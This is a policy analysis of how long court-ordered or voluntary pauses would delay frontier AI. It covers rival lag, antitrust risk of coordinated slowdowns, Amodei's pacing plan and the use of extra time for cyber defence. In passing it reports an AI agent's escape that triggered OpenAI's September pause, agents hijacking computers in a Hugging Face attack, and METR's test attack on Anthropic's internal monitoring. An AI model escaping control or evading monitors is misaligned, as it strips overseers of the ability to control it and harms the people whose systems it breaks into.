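A court can slow one company's research by ordering it to stop training models and using them internally. But the company's rivals can keep working, and one of them may soon reach the point where the first company stopped. How long a halt delays the frontier therefore depends on how far behind those rivals are.

### How long a halt delays the frontier

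Suppose the leading developer stops for a time *d*, and the next developer is a time *L* behind, meaning that it reaches each level of capability *L* later than the leader. If the leader restarts before its rival catches up, the frontier is late by *d*. If the halt lasts longer than *L*, the rival takes the lead and moves the frontier forward itself, *L* later than the old leader would have done. The delay is at most the smaller of the two numbers:

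delay to the frontier = min(*d*, *L*)

If a judge halted the leader for six months and its nearest rival was one month behind, the halt would delay the frontier by one month, or about 1.25 ECI points. Over the other five months, the leader would lose customers, but the public would gain no extra time to prepare.

An order against all five defendants in the nonprofits' suit would cause a longer delay because it would stop the closest rivals too. The closest remaining rivals would probably be other developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. If they are four months behind the frontier, a six-month halt would delay it by four months, or about 5 ECI points.

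| Length of halt | Delay if only the leader stops (rival one month behind) | Delay if all five stop (nearest outsider four months behind) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 2 weeks | 2 weeks |
| 3 months | 1 month | 3 months |
| 6 months | 1 month | 4 months |
| 2 years | 1 month | 4 months |

After four months, a longer order against the same five companies achieves nothing more. The plaintiffs would have to bind more developers instead.

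Like the earlier estimates for pauses, these figures assume that a halted company makes no progress and never recovers the lost time. They also assume that the followers keep their pace and do not depend on the leader's outputs. A follower might speed up, for example by hiring the leader's idle researchers or renting its idle chips. But a follower that learns from the leader's published methods, or trains on its models' answers, would slow down once it had nothing new to copy. The delay could then be longer than *L*, though no longer than *d*. Leading is also harder because a follower already knows that the next step is possible.

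### How far behind the rivals are

The lead on the ECI has changed at least twice since OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Google's Gemini 3 Pro passed GPT-5 by about four points that November, and OpenAI was ahead again by September 2026 with GPT-6 Astra. Google took little more than three months to pass GPT-5, so the gap between the top companies is probably a few months at most and often much less.

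Estimates for open-weight models vary more. Epoch AI calculated in October 2025 that they trailed the best models by about three months on average. That December, the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, put the gap at four to eight months. Epoch also estimated that Chinese models were about seven months behind American ones on average between 2023 and the end of 2025. Chinese companies make many of the best open-weight models, so Epoch's two figures seem inconsistent, but they cover different groups of models, and an average over several years can hide a recent change. Four months is a reasonable working figure, but a seven-month gap would nearly double the longest delay that an order against the five companies could cause.

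The lag may also differ between skills. An open-weight developer could be eight months behind overall but only three in hacking, and governments preparing for cyberattacks would care about the hacking lag.

These estimates compare released models, so they can understate how far open-weight developers are behind the leader's internal models. If a leader's best internal model is two months ahead of its products, and open-weight developers release theirs immediately, a four-month lag between products is a six-month lag behind that internal model.

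### Moving work out of a court's reach

A developer could try to escape an order by doing the work somewhere else. This would not help much if the order bound the company wherever it operated, because a court with power over a company can punish it for what it does elsewhere. In *Steele v. Bulova Watch Co.* (1952), the US Supreme Court allowed a federal court in Texas to stop a Texan from selling watches under the Bulova name in Mexico. Injunctions usually also cover a company's employees and anyone who knowingly helps it evade the order, so moving the work to a new foreign subsidiary would offer little protection. Moving would help much more if the order covered only conduct in one state, as a Florida order might.

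A long halt at OpenAI might also send some of its best staff to competitors outside the order, because California refuses to enforce most contracts that would stop them from moving. They would not be allowed to take OpenAI's code or trade secrets, but they would take their skills and general experience. This would speed up the followers and shorten *L* without anyone breaking the order.

### Whether a slowdown would hand the lead to China

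President Trump has rejected calls to slow AI development and said in Ireland that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*. If China is the competitor that matters, the risk of losing the lead depends on how long a halt lasts and which developers it covers. A halt at OpenAI alone would most likely pass the lead to another American company. If Chinese developers are seven months behind, a six-month halt at every American developer would cut the American lead to one month, and a one-year halt would put Chinese developers five months ahead.

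That calculation assumes that Chinese developers could keep their pace after catching up, which is doubtful. The United States restricts their access to the best chips, which frontier developers use in huge numbers. Liang Wenfeng, founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. But American policy has wavered, and in December 2025 Trump said that he would let Nvidia sell its H200, a powerful chip but not its newest, to approved customers in China.

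Chinese developers may also depend on American models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. If Chinese developers owe much of their progress to training on American models' answers (distillation), a halt on new American models would slow them too. They could still distill existing models, though, and DeepSeek has published enough original research to show that it does not rely on distillation alone.

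China's own rules do less to slow its developers. Its 2023 measures on generative AI require security assessments for some public services, but exempt models that a company does not offer to the public. Like an American ban on release, they do not restrict internal research.

Alberto, a blogger, argues in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that China is too far behind for a slowdown to threaten the Western lead. That seems right for pauses of a few weeks or months, which include every voluntary pause of 2026. The threat to that lead becomes a serious concern if a halt lasts a year or more, and nobody has good evidence on how fast Chinese developers would move if they had to lead.

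### Amodei's proposal and the July letter

Developers could delay the frontier for longer if they slowed together. Suppose the leader pauses for six weeks and its rival is four weeks behind. If the rival carries on, the frontier is delayed by four weeks, but if the rival also pauses for two weeks, the delay is six. A pause by one company makes a pause by another more useful, so each has a reason to ask what the other will do.

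Huamani reports that in July 2026, high-ranking employees of several leading developers signed a statement that acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and called on the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development.

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He worried that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that the attack on Hugging Face could be a preview of something worse. He warned that within 6 to 12 months, more capable agents could create a lasting network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He thought "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels could greatly reduce the risk, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps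 to pace AI development*.

An extra year is far longer than the four months that a halt at the five companies would be likely to gain. Amodei's plan would therefore have to cover more developers or hold the followers back. It has three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives independent evaluators permanent, employee-like access, so that they can check whether it follows its own safety rules.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
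3. Democratic governments seek agreements with China and other authoritarian states, starting with a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons and possibly ending with a full pause.

Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that the second step might work through checkpoints. For example, a model that could break into computers at a certain success rate would have to pass agreed safety tests before anyone developed it further. Developers might also limit the computing power they use in training or how much AI research they leave to AI.

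Altman replied the same day that he agreed about pacing the frontier and that OpenAI would also accept evaluators. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, also expressed support. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk endorsed the call but added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would be close to a voluntary ban on release and would mainly widen the internal gap. Zuckerberg did not endorse the plan. He argued that developers already have a strong incentive to fix their models because customers will not buy a dangerous product.

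Amodei also wants tighter controls on chips and distillation so that China does not overtake the United States during a slowdown. The New Indian Express sees a tension in asking America to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. The two aims can fit together, since a larger lead would let American developers slow for longer without losing it. But a two-player model of an AI race from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, which the newspaper also describes, gives some reason for doubt. In one of the model's four outcomes, the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it. This ends when the laggard comes to fear a catastrophe more, rather than when its chip supply is cut. On this view, giving Beijing evidence about dangerous incidents could be more useful than export controls, although a two-player model leaves out most of the companies involved.

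An international limit would also be hard to verify. Amodei compares a possible "speed limit" on self-improving AI to the SALT agreements on nuclear missiles. Satellites could count missile launchers, but a data centre training an AI's successor looks the same from outside as one serving customers. Evaluators inside the companies could tell the difference, but China would have to let them in too. China's state-run Global Times dismissed Amodei's essay as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and protect an American monopoly.

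### The subscribers' antitrust suit

Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and asked the government for a narrow waiver. Six days later, the four subscribers filed their proposed class action against Anthropic and three rivals. They rely on antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade.

The subscribers have to prove an agreement. They say it began to take shape with the July letter and that the companies mostly made it in public on 12 September, when Altman, Musk and Hassabis answered Amodei. Competitors can break the law without a signed contract or a secret meeting. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the US Supreme Court inferred an agreement between film distributors who had all received the same proposal, knew the others had received it, and then acted on it.

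But the distributors had changed their terms of business, and the subscribers need similar evidence that the companies slowed down because of the exchange. Publicly approving of an idea is weak evidence of that. Nobody named a rate of progress, a start date or a penalty for carrying on. Altman matched only one specific promise, to admit evaluators, which does not limit what a company may build. Amodei's request for a waiver also suggests he thought the hard part of the agreement was still to come. The July letter helps the subscribers even less, because employees signed it and it asked for government action. Companies generally have a right to lobby the government together, and the subscribers do not object to that.

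The subscribers must also identify a restraint. Classic cartels raise prices by producing less, but an agreement to improve products more slowly can harm customers in a similar way. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir mais le droit de la concurrence* reports that the European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion for agreeing not to clean exhaust gases better than the law required. The subscribers can argue that AI companies similarly agreed to hold back capability. OpenAI's September pause fits this claim poorly because it followed an agent's escape and ended within 11 days.

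The subscribers may be more interested in Anthropic's conduct. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) described steps that Anthropic had taken on its own. One was to delay pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, according to a passage quoted in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026). The subscribers could present this delay as proof that the slowdown was real. Anthropic can answer that it acted alone, which the subscribers accept is lawful.

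Harm to consumers may be the hardest part to prove. The subscribers argue that slower progress makes a paid subscription less valuable. To prove this, they have to estimate how much the agreement delayed development and show which better models they would have had without it. The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) reports a similar case in which consumers accused Google of holding back innovation in search. Judge Rita Lin dismissed their claims because they had no evidence that better search options would otherwise have been available. The AI subscribers do not need such evidence yet, but they will need it before a trial.

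If the plaintiffs succeed, the damages could be large. Suppose 50 million subscribers pay $20 a month, and an agreement to slow development makes the service worth 5% less for six months. Each subscriber loses $1 a month, for a total of $300 million, which antitrust law triples to $900 million. Others could bring the same claim, including businesses with far larger AI bills.

The court must then choose how to judge the restraint. Some agreements, such as price fixing and agreements between competitors simply to limit output, are illegal *per se*, so defendants cannot justify them by pointing to their benefits. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason. The plaintiff first shows substantial harm to competition, the defendant then offers a benefit to competition, and the plaintiff can reply that the defendant could have achieved it with less harm. Holland & Knight thinks the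 choice of standard would decide the outcome for an AI pacing agreement. A promise that "we will all slow down" looks much more like a *per se* violation than a joint safety project whose members set their own release dates.

The subscribers accept that each company may slow down by itself. The Indian Express' *Sued for seeking 'safer AI'* compares this to carmakers separately deciding to add a safety feature before building faster cars, and contrasts it with carmakers agreeing not to build faster cars for several years. The distinction makes sense in antitrust law but creates a problem for anyone who wants to slow frontier development. A company that slows down alone is legally safe, but the public gains only as much time as the company's lead over its rivals. A longer delay requires the rivals to slow down too, and agreeing to do so exposes the companies to a lawsuit.

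No judge had ruled on these questions by mid-November. SpaceX's AI unit had tried to separate itself from the case, and the subscribers objected to its attempt to invoke arbitration, in which a private arbitrator decides a dispute instead of a court (Koenig (2026)). In the latest reported step, the judge refused to separate the company, according to *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton (2026)), published on 16 November. In a separate case, a California federal judge refused to send ChatGPT users' claims against Microsoft to arbitration but threw out their antitrust claim, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*. The subscribers could likewise win the procedural arguments and still lose the case.

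### Whether safety can justify an agreement

The most awkward precedent for the companies is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society stopped its members from competing on price and argued that cheap engineering would lead to dangerous buildings. The US Supreme Court refused to consider this argument, holding that the Sherman Act assumes competition is good and that anyone who thinks it too dangerous in a particular industry should ask Congress for an exception. Developers who defended a joint slowdown by saying the AI race is dangerous would be making much the same argument.

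Developers could do better by arguing that an agreement improves competition. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, says agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and are protected by the doctrine of ancillary restraints. Under that doctrine, a restraint may be lawful if it is reasonably necessary to a legitimate joint project. For example, developers might run a shared test of whether models can escape a sandbox, and agree not to release a model until it passes. John Bergmayer of Public Knowledge, a consumer group, thinks the companies have put themselves in a difficult position by talking about slowing down. He suggests they could have emphasised common safety procedures and treated slower releases as a consequence.

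Companies in an industry often set safety standards together, and courts usually judge these standards under the rule of reason. But companies can also use a standard to shut out a competitor. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit had packed a standards meeting with their own voters to keep plastic conduit out of a building code. The US Supreme Court upheld a ruling in favor of the plastic conduit maker. AI developers would face less antitrust risk if independent experts set the safety tests and small companies could also pass them.

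The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked competition experts whether the law needed to change. Most rejected an exemption, though many wanted official guidance. One warned that the *Professional Engineers* decision arguably prevents courts from weighing safety against harm to competition. Another thought ordinary rule-of-reason analysis could deal with legitimate cooperation. Joint testing and sharing information about dangerous behaviour therefore look fairly safe under antitrust law. An agreed limit on how fast models may improve looks much riskier, even if every company that signs it is sincere.

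European law would raise similar problems. Huijts, in *Pacing Frontier AI Models*, thinks that careful discussions of common safety standards may be possible under EU competition rules if they do not keep new companies out of the market.

### Legal ways to slow together

Companies can ask the government about a proposed arrangement in advance. The Justice Department says in a business review letter whether it plans to challenge the arrangement, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can give advisory opinions. Stanley Woodward, who heads the department's antitrust division, said that any frontier developer with a concern "would get a meeting", according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. He also mentioned a 2014 statement in which the government reassured companies about sharing information on cyber threats. That statement covers technical warnings, such as signs of an attack,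 and does not settle whether companies may agree on the pace of development. Subscribers and states could still sue even if the companies received a favourable letter.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act offers companies partial protection from antitrust liability. It requires courts to judge qualifying joint research under the rule of reason, and it removes triple damages if the companies notify the government. This could help with joint safety research, but the law is meant to promote research and is a poor fit for an agreement to stop it.

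Congress could pass an antitrust exemption. Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies had asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad one by early October. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson described regulation combined with an antitrust exemption as "moat-digging", meaning it would protect established companies from competition. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption to begin work on common safety requirements.

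Critics have good reason to suspect that a slowdown would benefit the leading developers. The French developer Mistral says that some established companies want regulation that favours them over competitors, and The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* warns that small companies could not afford to comply with the proposed rules. But an agreement that covered only the leaders would be a bad way to protect their lead, because rivals could catch up. Critics have more reason to suspect rules that also bind the followers, but unfortunately those rules would also delay the frontier the longest.

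Direct regulation would make an agreement unnecessary. If a law required safety tests before training, each company could obey it without promising anything to its rivals. Amodei prefers this route because it covers companies that would not cooperate voluntarily. In his November essay he proposed five principles for legislation, including a speed limit on self-improving AI. The government could also block internal training or use of a model if the risk was unacceptable. Such a law could slow developers for as long as Congress wanted, but it would not bind developers in China.

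The president already has a narrower power under the Defense Production Act. Section 708 lets the government organise voluntary agreements between companies to deal with threats to national defence, and gives companies a defence against antitrust claims over actions they take under those agreements. Officials used it during the COVID-19 pandemic to coordinate medical supplies. A president could try to use it for AI safety, but Trump has shown no wish to slow the industry.

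A court order against all five defendants in the nonprofits' suit would also reduce the antitrust risk. A company that obeys an injunction it fought in court is not conspiring with the other companies bound by it. The nonprofits could therefore, in principle, obtain a joint slowdown that the developers could not safely arrange themselves. A settlement would be riskier, because if all five companies negotiated the same limits with the nonprofits, subscribers could call it an agreement between competitors, and a judge's approval would not necessarily protect it.

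## What governments and the public could do with more time

Even an order against all five developers would probably delay the frontier by only about four months, and the voluntary pauses of 2026 lasted days or weeks. Whether so little time is useful depends on the task. A website owner can fix many of the site's security problems in an afternoon, while a state may need well over a year to pass a law and bring it into force.

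### How long preparation takes

Most preparation is fairly ordinary work. Programmers repair software, makers of synthetic DNA check orders for dangerous sequences, and evaluators test models. Legislators write rules, officials plan for emergencies, and workers learn new skills.

| Task | Example | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Patching software | A serious flaw found by Anthropic's Mythos Preview, on average | 2 weeks |
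| Testing safeguards | METR's attack on part of Anthropic's internal monitoring | 3 weeks |
| Planning for emergencies | US–Soviet hotline of 1963, from signed agreement to working line | 71 days |
| Developing a vaccine | COVID-19, from published genetic sequence to first US authorisation | 11 months |
| Screening DNA orders | US rules, from the order to write them in October 2023 to their planned start in April 2025 | 18 months |
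| Passing a law | New York's RAISE Act, from the legislature's vote to its start date | Over 18 months |
| Helping workers adjust | Longest income support for retraining under the US Trade Adjustment Assistance programme | 130 weeks |

Governments can also undo preparations. Nine days after the DNA rules were due to apply, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace them.

Suppose a hospital needs five months to replace software that AI-assisted hackers could break into, and the AI they need will be widely available in four. The hospital will be exposed for one month. In general, if a task takes *T*, people have *A* before the danger arrives, and a lawsuit adds a delay *d*, then:

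time exposed = max(0, *T* − *A* − *d*)

A two-week delay would cut the hospital's exposure from a month to about two weeks, but only if its staff had started work before the danger arrived. If they wait until then, the hospital will be exposed for five months with or without the delay.

A delay brings a release under a new law only if it moves the release past the date the law takes effect. If a developer moved a release from 20 December 2026 to 5 January 2027, New York's requirements for new models would apply to it. A delay of the same length in July would not have changed whether those requirements applied.

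### The adaptation buffer

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, proposed a way to think about this time in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (Toner, 2025). She starts by observing that training the best model of the day becomes more expensive every year, while matching any fixed level of capability quickly becomes cheaper. A task that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a good laptop only a couple of years later.

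A government that wanted to keep a dangerous skill from terrorists forever would therefore have to watch more and more people and computers. Toner thinks this would fail and threaten freedom. She suggests using the adaptation buffer, the time before a new frontier capability becomes widely available, when defenders know roughly what attackers will soon be able to do.

Governments and the public can respond at several points. To prevent a cyberattack, a developer might check who is using its best hacking tools. Software companies can fix flaws so that an attack fails, and hospitals can keep backups to recover quickly if one succeeds. Toner's own examples include training the operators of critical infrastructure, screening DNA orders and stockpiling protective equipment. Much of this work doesn't require AI.

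Toner describes two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay the spread of a new capability, or forecasters can warn people about it earlier.

A halt to all development would delay a new capability without lengthening the buffer, the time between its first appearance and its spread. If a capability would have appeared in January and spread in May, a three-month halt at every developer would move those dates to April and August, leaving the buffer at four months. People would get three extra months before the capability appeared, when they could only guess what to prepare for. A three-month delay to general release could lengthen the buffer if defenders had early access and no rival released the same capability first. Release bans do little to slow research, but they may help more against misuse than a development halt of the same length.

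Toner warns that the buffer may be too short, or that a new technique could suddenly make already downloaded models much better at hacking. She also limits her argument to people misusing AI and is much less confident that adaptation would work against AI systems that escape control. The attack on Hugging Face supports her caution, because the victims had no buffer.

### The limited release of Mythos Preview

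Anthropic ran the largest test of this idea so far. On 7 April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find unknown software flaws and write programs to exploit them. It withheld the model from the public and gave access to about 50 organisations, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, CrowdStrike and Google, under a programme called Project Glasswing. The Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit, warned that month that "current patch cycles" were not built for what was coming, according to IT Brew's *With Project Glasswing, CSA warns IT pros to prepare* (2026).

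On 2 June Anthropic began expanding Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water and healthcare. The company expected many other developers to have similar models within 6 to 12 months (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, Anthropic, 2026). A week later it released Fable 5, a public version with safeguards against its use for hacking (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). The first partners had 63 days before the public got a Mythos-level model, and the new ones had at most seven. The safeguards kept the most dangerous abilities from ordinary users, so the partners' head start continued after the release.

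By 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of Firefox. Most partners have not published how many they fixed.

More detailed figures exist for open-source software, which anyone may read and reuse and which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic used Mythos Preview and other Claude models to scan this software itself. The May figures below come from The Decoder (2026) and the November ones from Anthropic (2026):

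| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

Maintainers patched 532 flaws in the 164 days between the two counts, or about 3.2 a day, while Anthropic reported about 21 a day. At that rate of patching, maintainers would have fixed about 36 flaws during the 11 days of OpenAI's September pause, and would fix about 400 during a four-month delay. They would need nearly four years to patch the 4,458 reported flaws that remained in November.

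That estimate is rough. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an outside check, so some are wrong, and the company may not know about every patch. But people are clearly the bottleneck. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they needed time to design patches. Anthropic also had thousands of confirmed flaws it had not yet reported, although some were duplicates.

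For these maintainers, extra help would be as good as extra time. If they could patch twice as fast, they would fix as many flaws in four months as they would in eight at the present rate. Paying for more maintainers would also be much cheaper than stopping several frontier developers from working, and it wouldn't require a court order.

Companies that own their software can fix flaws much faster. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's Claude Security product used an ordinary public model to patch over 2,100 flaws, about 100 a day. Many of these were probably easier to fix, but the customers could also change their own code without waiting for a volunteer to read a report.

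Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck thinks Anthropic exaggerated what Mythos Preview could do. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (VulnCheck, 2026), he counts 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, and only 15 new fixes since September. Anthropic's figure for the same date is 629, which includes fixes by maintainers who never replied to the company. Both figures are small compared with the 5,087 reports.

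Garrity also found that the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports as not being security flaws. They had confirmed six as low severity and had not yet assessed the other nine. Of 442 publicly catalogued flaws that he traced to Anthropic, attackers had exploited only two. He takes this as a sign that the danger was overstated, but attackers would also exploit few of the flaws if maintainers were fixing the important ones in time.

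The limited release helped, mostly at large companies with their own security staff. Anthropic ended the limited release when it had safeguards for a public model, long before most of the reported open-source flaws had patches, and users still have to install a patch before it protects them.

### The Brotli flaw

Brotli is Google's data compression library, used in browsers, web servers and many other programs. On 27 February 2026, a Google engineer fixed a serious flaw in its source code. He described the change only as a way to "detect and report invalid stream earlier", according to iTnews' *Node2Shell flaw embedded in apps and dev tools far beyond Node.js* (2026). Google did not release a version with the fix until 21 October, 236 days later.

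OpenAI discovered the danger of a bug in Google's Brotli software while its agents were testing its defences during the September pause, The Straits Times reports. An attacker could take over a server by sending it malformed data. OpenAI told IBTimes UK (*Google's Brotli Bug Could Let Hackers Hijack Apps*, 2026) that Brotli's maintainers had not at first recognised the February change as a security fix. The security firm Wiz found affected software in 91% of cloud environments.

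Once people knew about the flaw, developers and attackers both moved quickly. Most of the affected projects issued updates within days. By 26 October, the security firm ELLIO had recorded attackers trying to exploit the flaw, according to Help Net Security's *Brotli bug reaches far beyond Node.js (CVE-2026-111497)* (2026). Some older versions of Node.js, a popular system for running web software, will never get a fix.

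Brotli's users could have had almost eight months to install the fix before attackers learned of the flaw. They lost that time because nobody had noticed what the fix was for. An AI pause improved preparedness by giving OpenAI's staff a reason to look, but they could have run the same tests without stopping any training.

### Government timetables

Few governments could complete a new policy within even the longest of the 2026 pauses, which lasted at most about 39 days.

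| Measure | Starting point | Next deadline or meeting | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China AI dialogue | Agreement in late September 2026 | Leaders' meeting, 18–19 November 2026 | About 8 weeks |
| White House accord: internal team and outside auditor | Signed 29 September 2026 | 31 December 2026 | 93 days |
| White House accord: board committee and minimum controls | Signed 29 September 2026 | 31 January 2027 | 124 days |
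| Federal task force's report on AI | Task force announced 4 October 2026 | About 1 February 2027 | 120 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | Legislature's vote, June 2025 | In force 1 January 2027 | Over 18 months |
| EU duties for high-risk AI | AI Act in force, August 2024 | 2 December 2027 | 40 months |

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a one-page voluntary agreement between the government and six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The companies promised internal controls on their models, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to review the results, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The accord had no detailed timetable until 3 December, when the companies met officials and set the deadlines in the table (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI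 accord on Thursday*, 2026). Officials cannot punish a company that misses a deadline.

New York's law has a firmer date, and Illinois will not require independent audits of frontier developers until 2028. The EU had planned to apply its duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, in August 2026. It postponed most of them until December 2027 and others until August 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The technical standards companies needed to comply were running late. These duties mostly concern uses of AI, and separate EU rules cover the development of the most capable models. Even so, a government that gains time may use it to postpone its own rules.

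The United States and China agreed in September to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold another exchange in November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* said the channel's value would depend on how the two sides defined an incident and who answered at each end. According to the US Treasury Secretary, Trump and Xi agreed in November that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that neither government put this in a written statement.

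Officials can act much faster when they already have the powers they need. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the US government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5. Anthropic said in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it could comply only by disabling both models for everyone. It restored global access to Fable 5 on 30 June after two weeks of work with officials, according to Fortune (2026). The government acted quickly but bluntly, and its letter did not explain its security concern in detail. To use a short pause well, governments would need to settle their powers and plans beforehand.

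No government appears to have planned work around the 2026 pauses. OpenAI disclosed its two-week summer pause only after it had ended, so officials could not have planned for it. They were busier during the September pause. Between 20 September and 1 October, Altman spoke to the UN Security Council, Trump and Xi reached their agreement, and the White House signed the accord. Trump also ordered officials to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

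The pause probably caused none of this. The summit would have happened anyway, and the accord responded to months of incidents and public concern. OpenAI resumed training two days after the companies signed the accord and 91 days before the accord's first deadline. The new federal task force did not adopt its charter until mid-October, as Gold reports in *White House's AI task force gets to work* (2026). Officials began several useful projects during the pause but finished none of the difficult ones.

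### The 2023 call for a six-month pause

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories, who included Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, asked every developer to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if developers refused. They wanted experts to use the time to write shared safety rules, and governments to use it to set up regulators.

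No leading developer announced a pause in response, and no government imposed one. Musk launched xAI and Anthropic released Claude 2 that July, and OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo in November. Altman had said in April that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5, but he did not present this as compliance with the letter.

Governments began to act even without a pause in AI development. Seven American companies made voluntary safety commitments to the White House in July 2023. President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October, and Britain hosted an international summit two days later and announced an AI Safety Institute. The letter may have helped by drawing attention to the subject, although ChatGPT had already done much of that.

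A six-month pause would have ended on about 22 September, more than five weeks before Biden's order. It would have been too short for officials to finish even this first serious American policy, unless the pause had made them work faster. Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Some politicians still want a pause. In November 2026, Representative Yassamin Ansari called on Congress not to wait until 2027 to pause advanced AI development and ban artificial superintelligence.

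### Arguments for releasing models sooner

OpenAI has long argued that gradual releases, which it calls iterative deployment, prepare society better than secrecy does. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), Altman wrote that a gradual transition lets people experience the benefits and drawbacks of AI, lets the economy adapt, and gives policymakers time to write rules. The company also learns from how customers use each model. If it waited several years and then released a far more capable model, everyone would have to adapt at once.

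This is a good argument against a long ban on release, which would probably end in a sudden jump in the capabilities of publicly available models. The response to ChatGPT also supports the argument, since many schools and legislatures began to take language models seriously only after millions of people had used one.

But officials do not always need a public release to recognize a model's risks. Most people could not use Mythos Preview, yet it started a wide discussion of AI and hacking. In June Trump ordered a voluntary system for officials to examine frontier models before public release. The law firm Crowell & Moring says the order seems to be a reaction to the cybersecurity risks of such models. A limited release with published test results can therefore give people much of the warning that a general release would.

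Gradual deployment also works only if institutions have time to respond between releases. If a law takes 18 months to come into force, a company that releases a model every two months will release about nine in that time. Popular releases may push rivals to hurry, as Google did after ChatGPT appeared. Customers could not have warned OpenAI about the 2026 break-ins that happened during tests and training, because they did not yet have the models involved.

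Altman wrote in 2023 that OpenAI would change its plans if deployment became too dangerous. By 2026 it had partly done so. Its president explained in *The Defender's Window* (Brockman, 2026) that it had begun to offer its cyber capabilities only to trusted defenders, but warned that their advantage would be brief because open-weight models were only a few months behind.

Brockman makes a strong case that defenders need these tools. He asked a public OpenAI model to check his personal website, and it found 13 problems in about 15 minutes and fixed them within roughly an hour. He has a commercial interest in such stories, since OpenAI sells the tools, and his website is far simpler than a hospital network. But his example fits the evidence from Claude Security that AI can help people fix their own systems quickly.

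The June export order is an example of what defenders might lose. Anthropic objected that the capability behind the order was "used every day by the defenders who keep systems safe" (quoted in devtake's *Days after opening Fable 5 to the public*). Nouri (2025) makes a broader complaint in *To defend against malicious AI*, that policymakers too often treat AI only as a threat to contain. The International Center for Law & Economics, a think tank, argues that relying too heavily on restrictions could weaken American security. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University calls nonproliferation "brittle" because it depends on a single chokepoint, and argues for spreading defences across society instead.

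These arguments are strongest against a ban that covers everyone. A court could bar a model's general release but still let defenders use it, much as Anthropic did in April. Someone would still have to choose the defenders, and small organisations would probably come last, as water companies and hospitals mostly did in Project Glasswing.

Delay also postpones the ordinary benefits of AI. Suppose a new model would save 10,000 lives a year by improving medical care. A six-month delay would mean 5,000 deaths that the model would have prevented. If the delay also made an attack that would kill a million people less likely, it would have to reduce the probability by more than half a percentage point to prevent more deaths than it caused. People who expect large benefits and small risks will reasonably oppose the delay, and nobody has measured the benefits or the risks well enough to prove them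 wrong.

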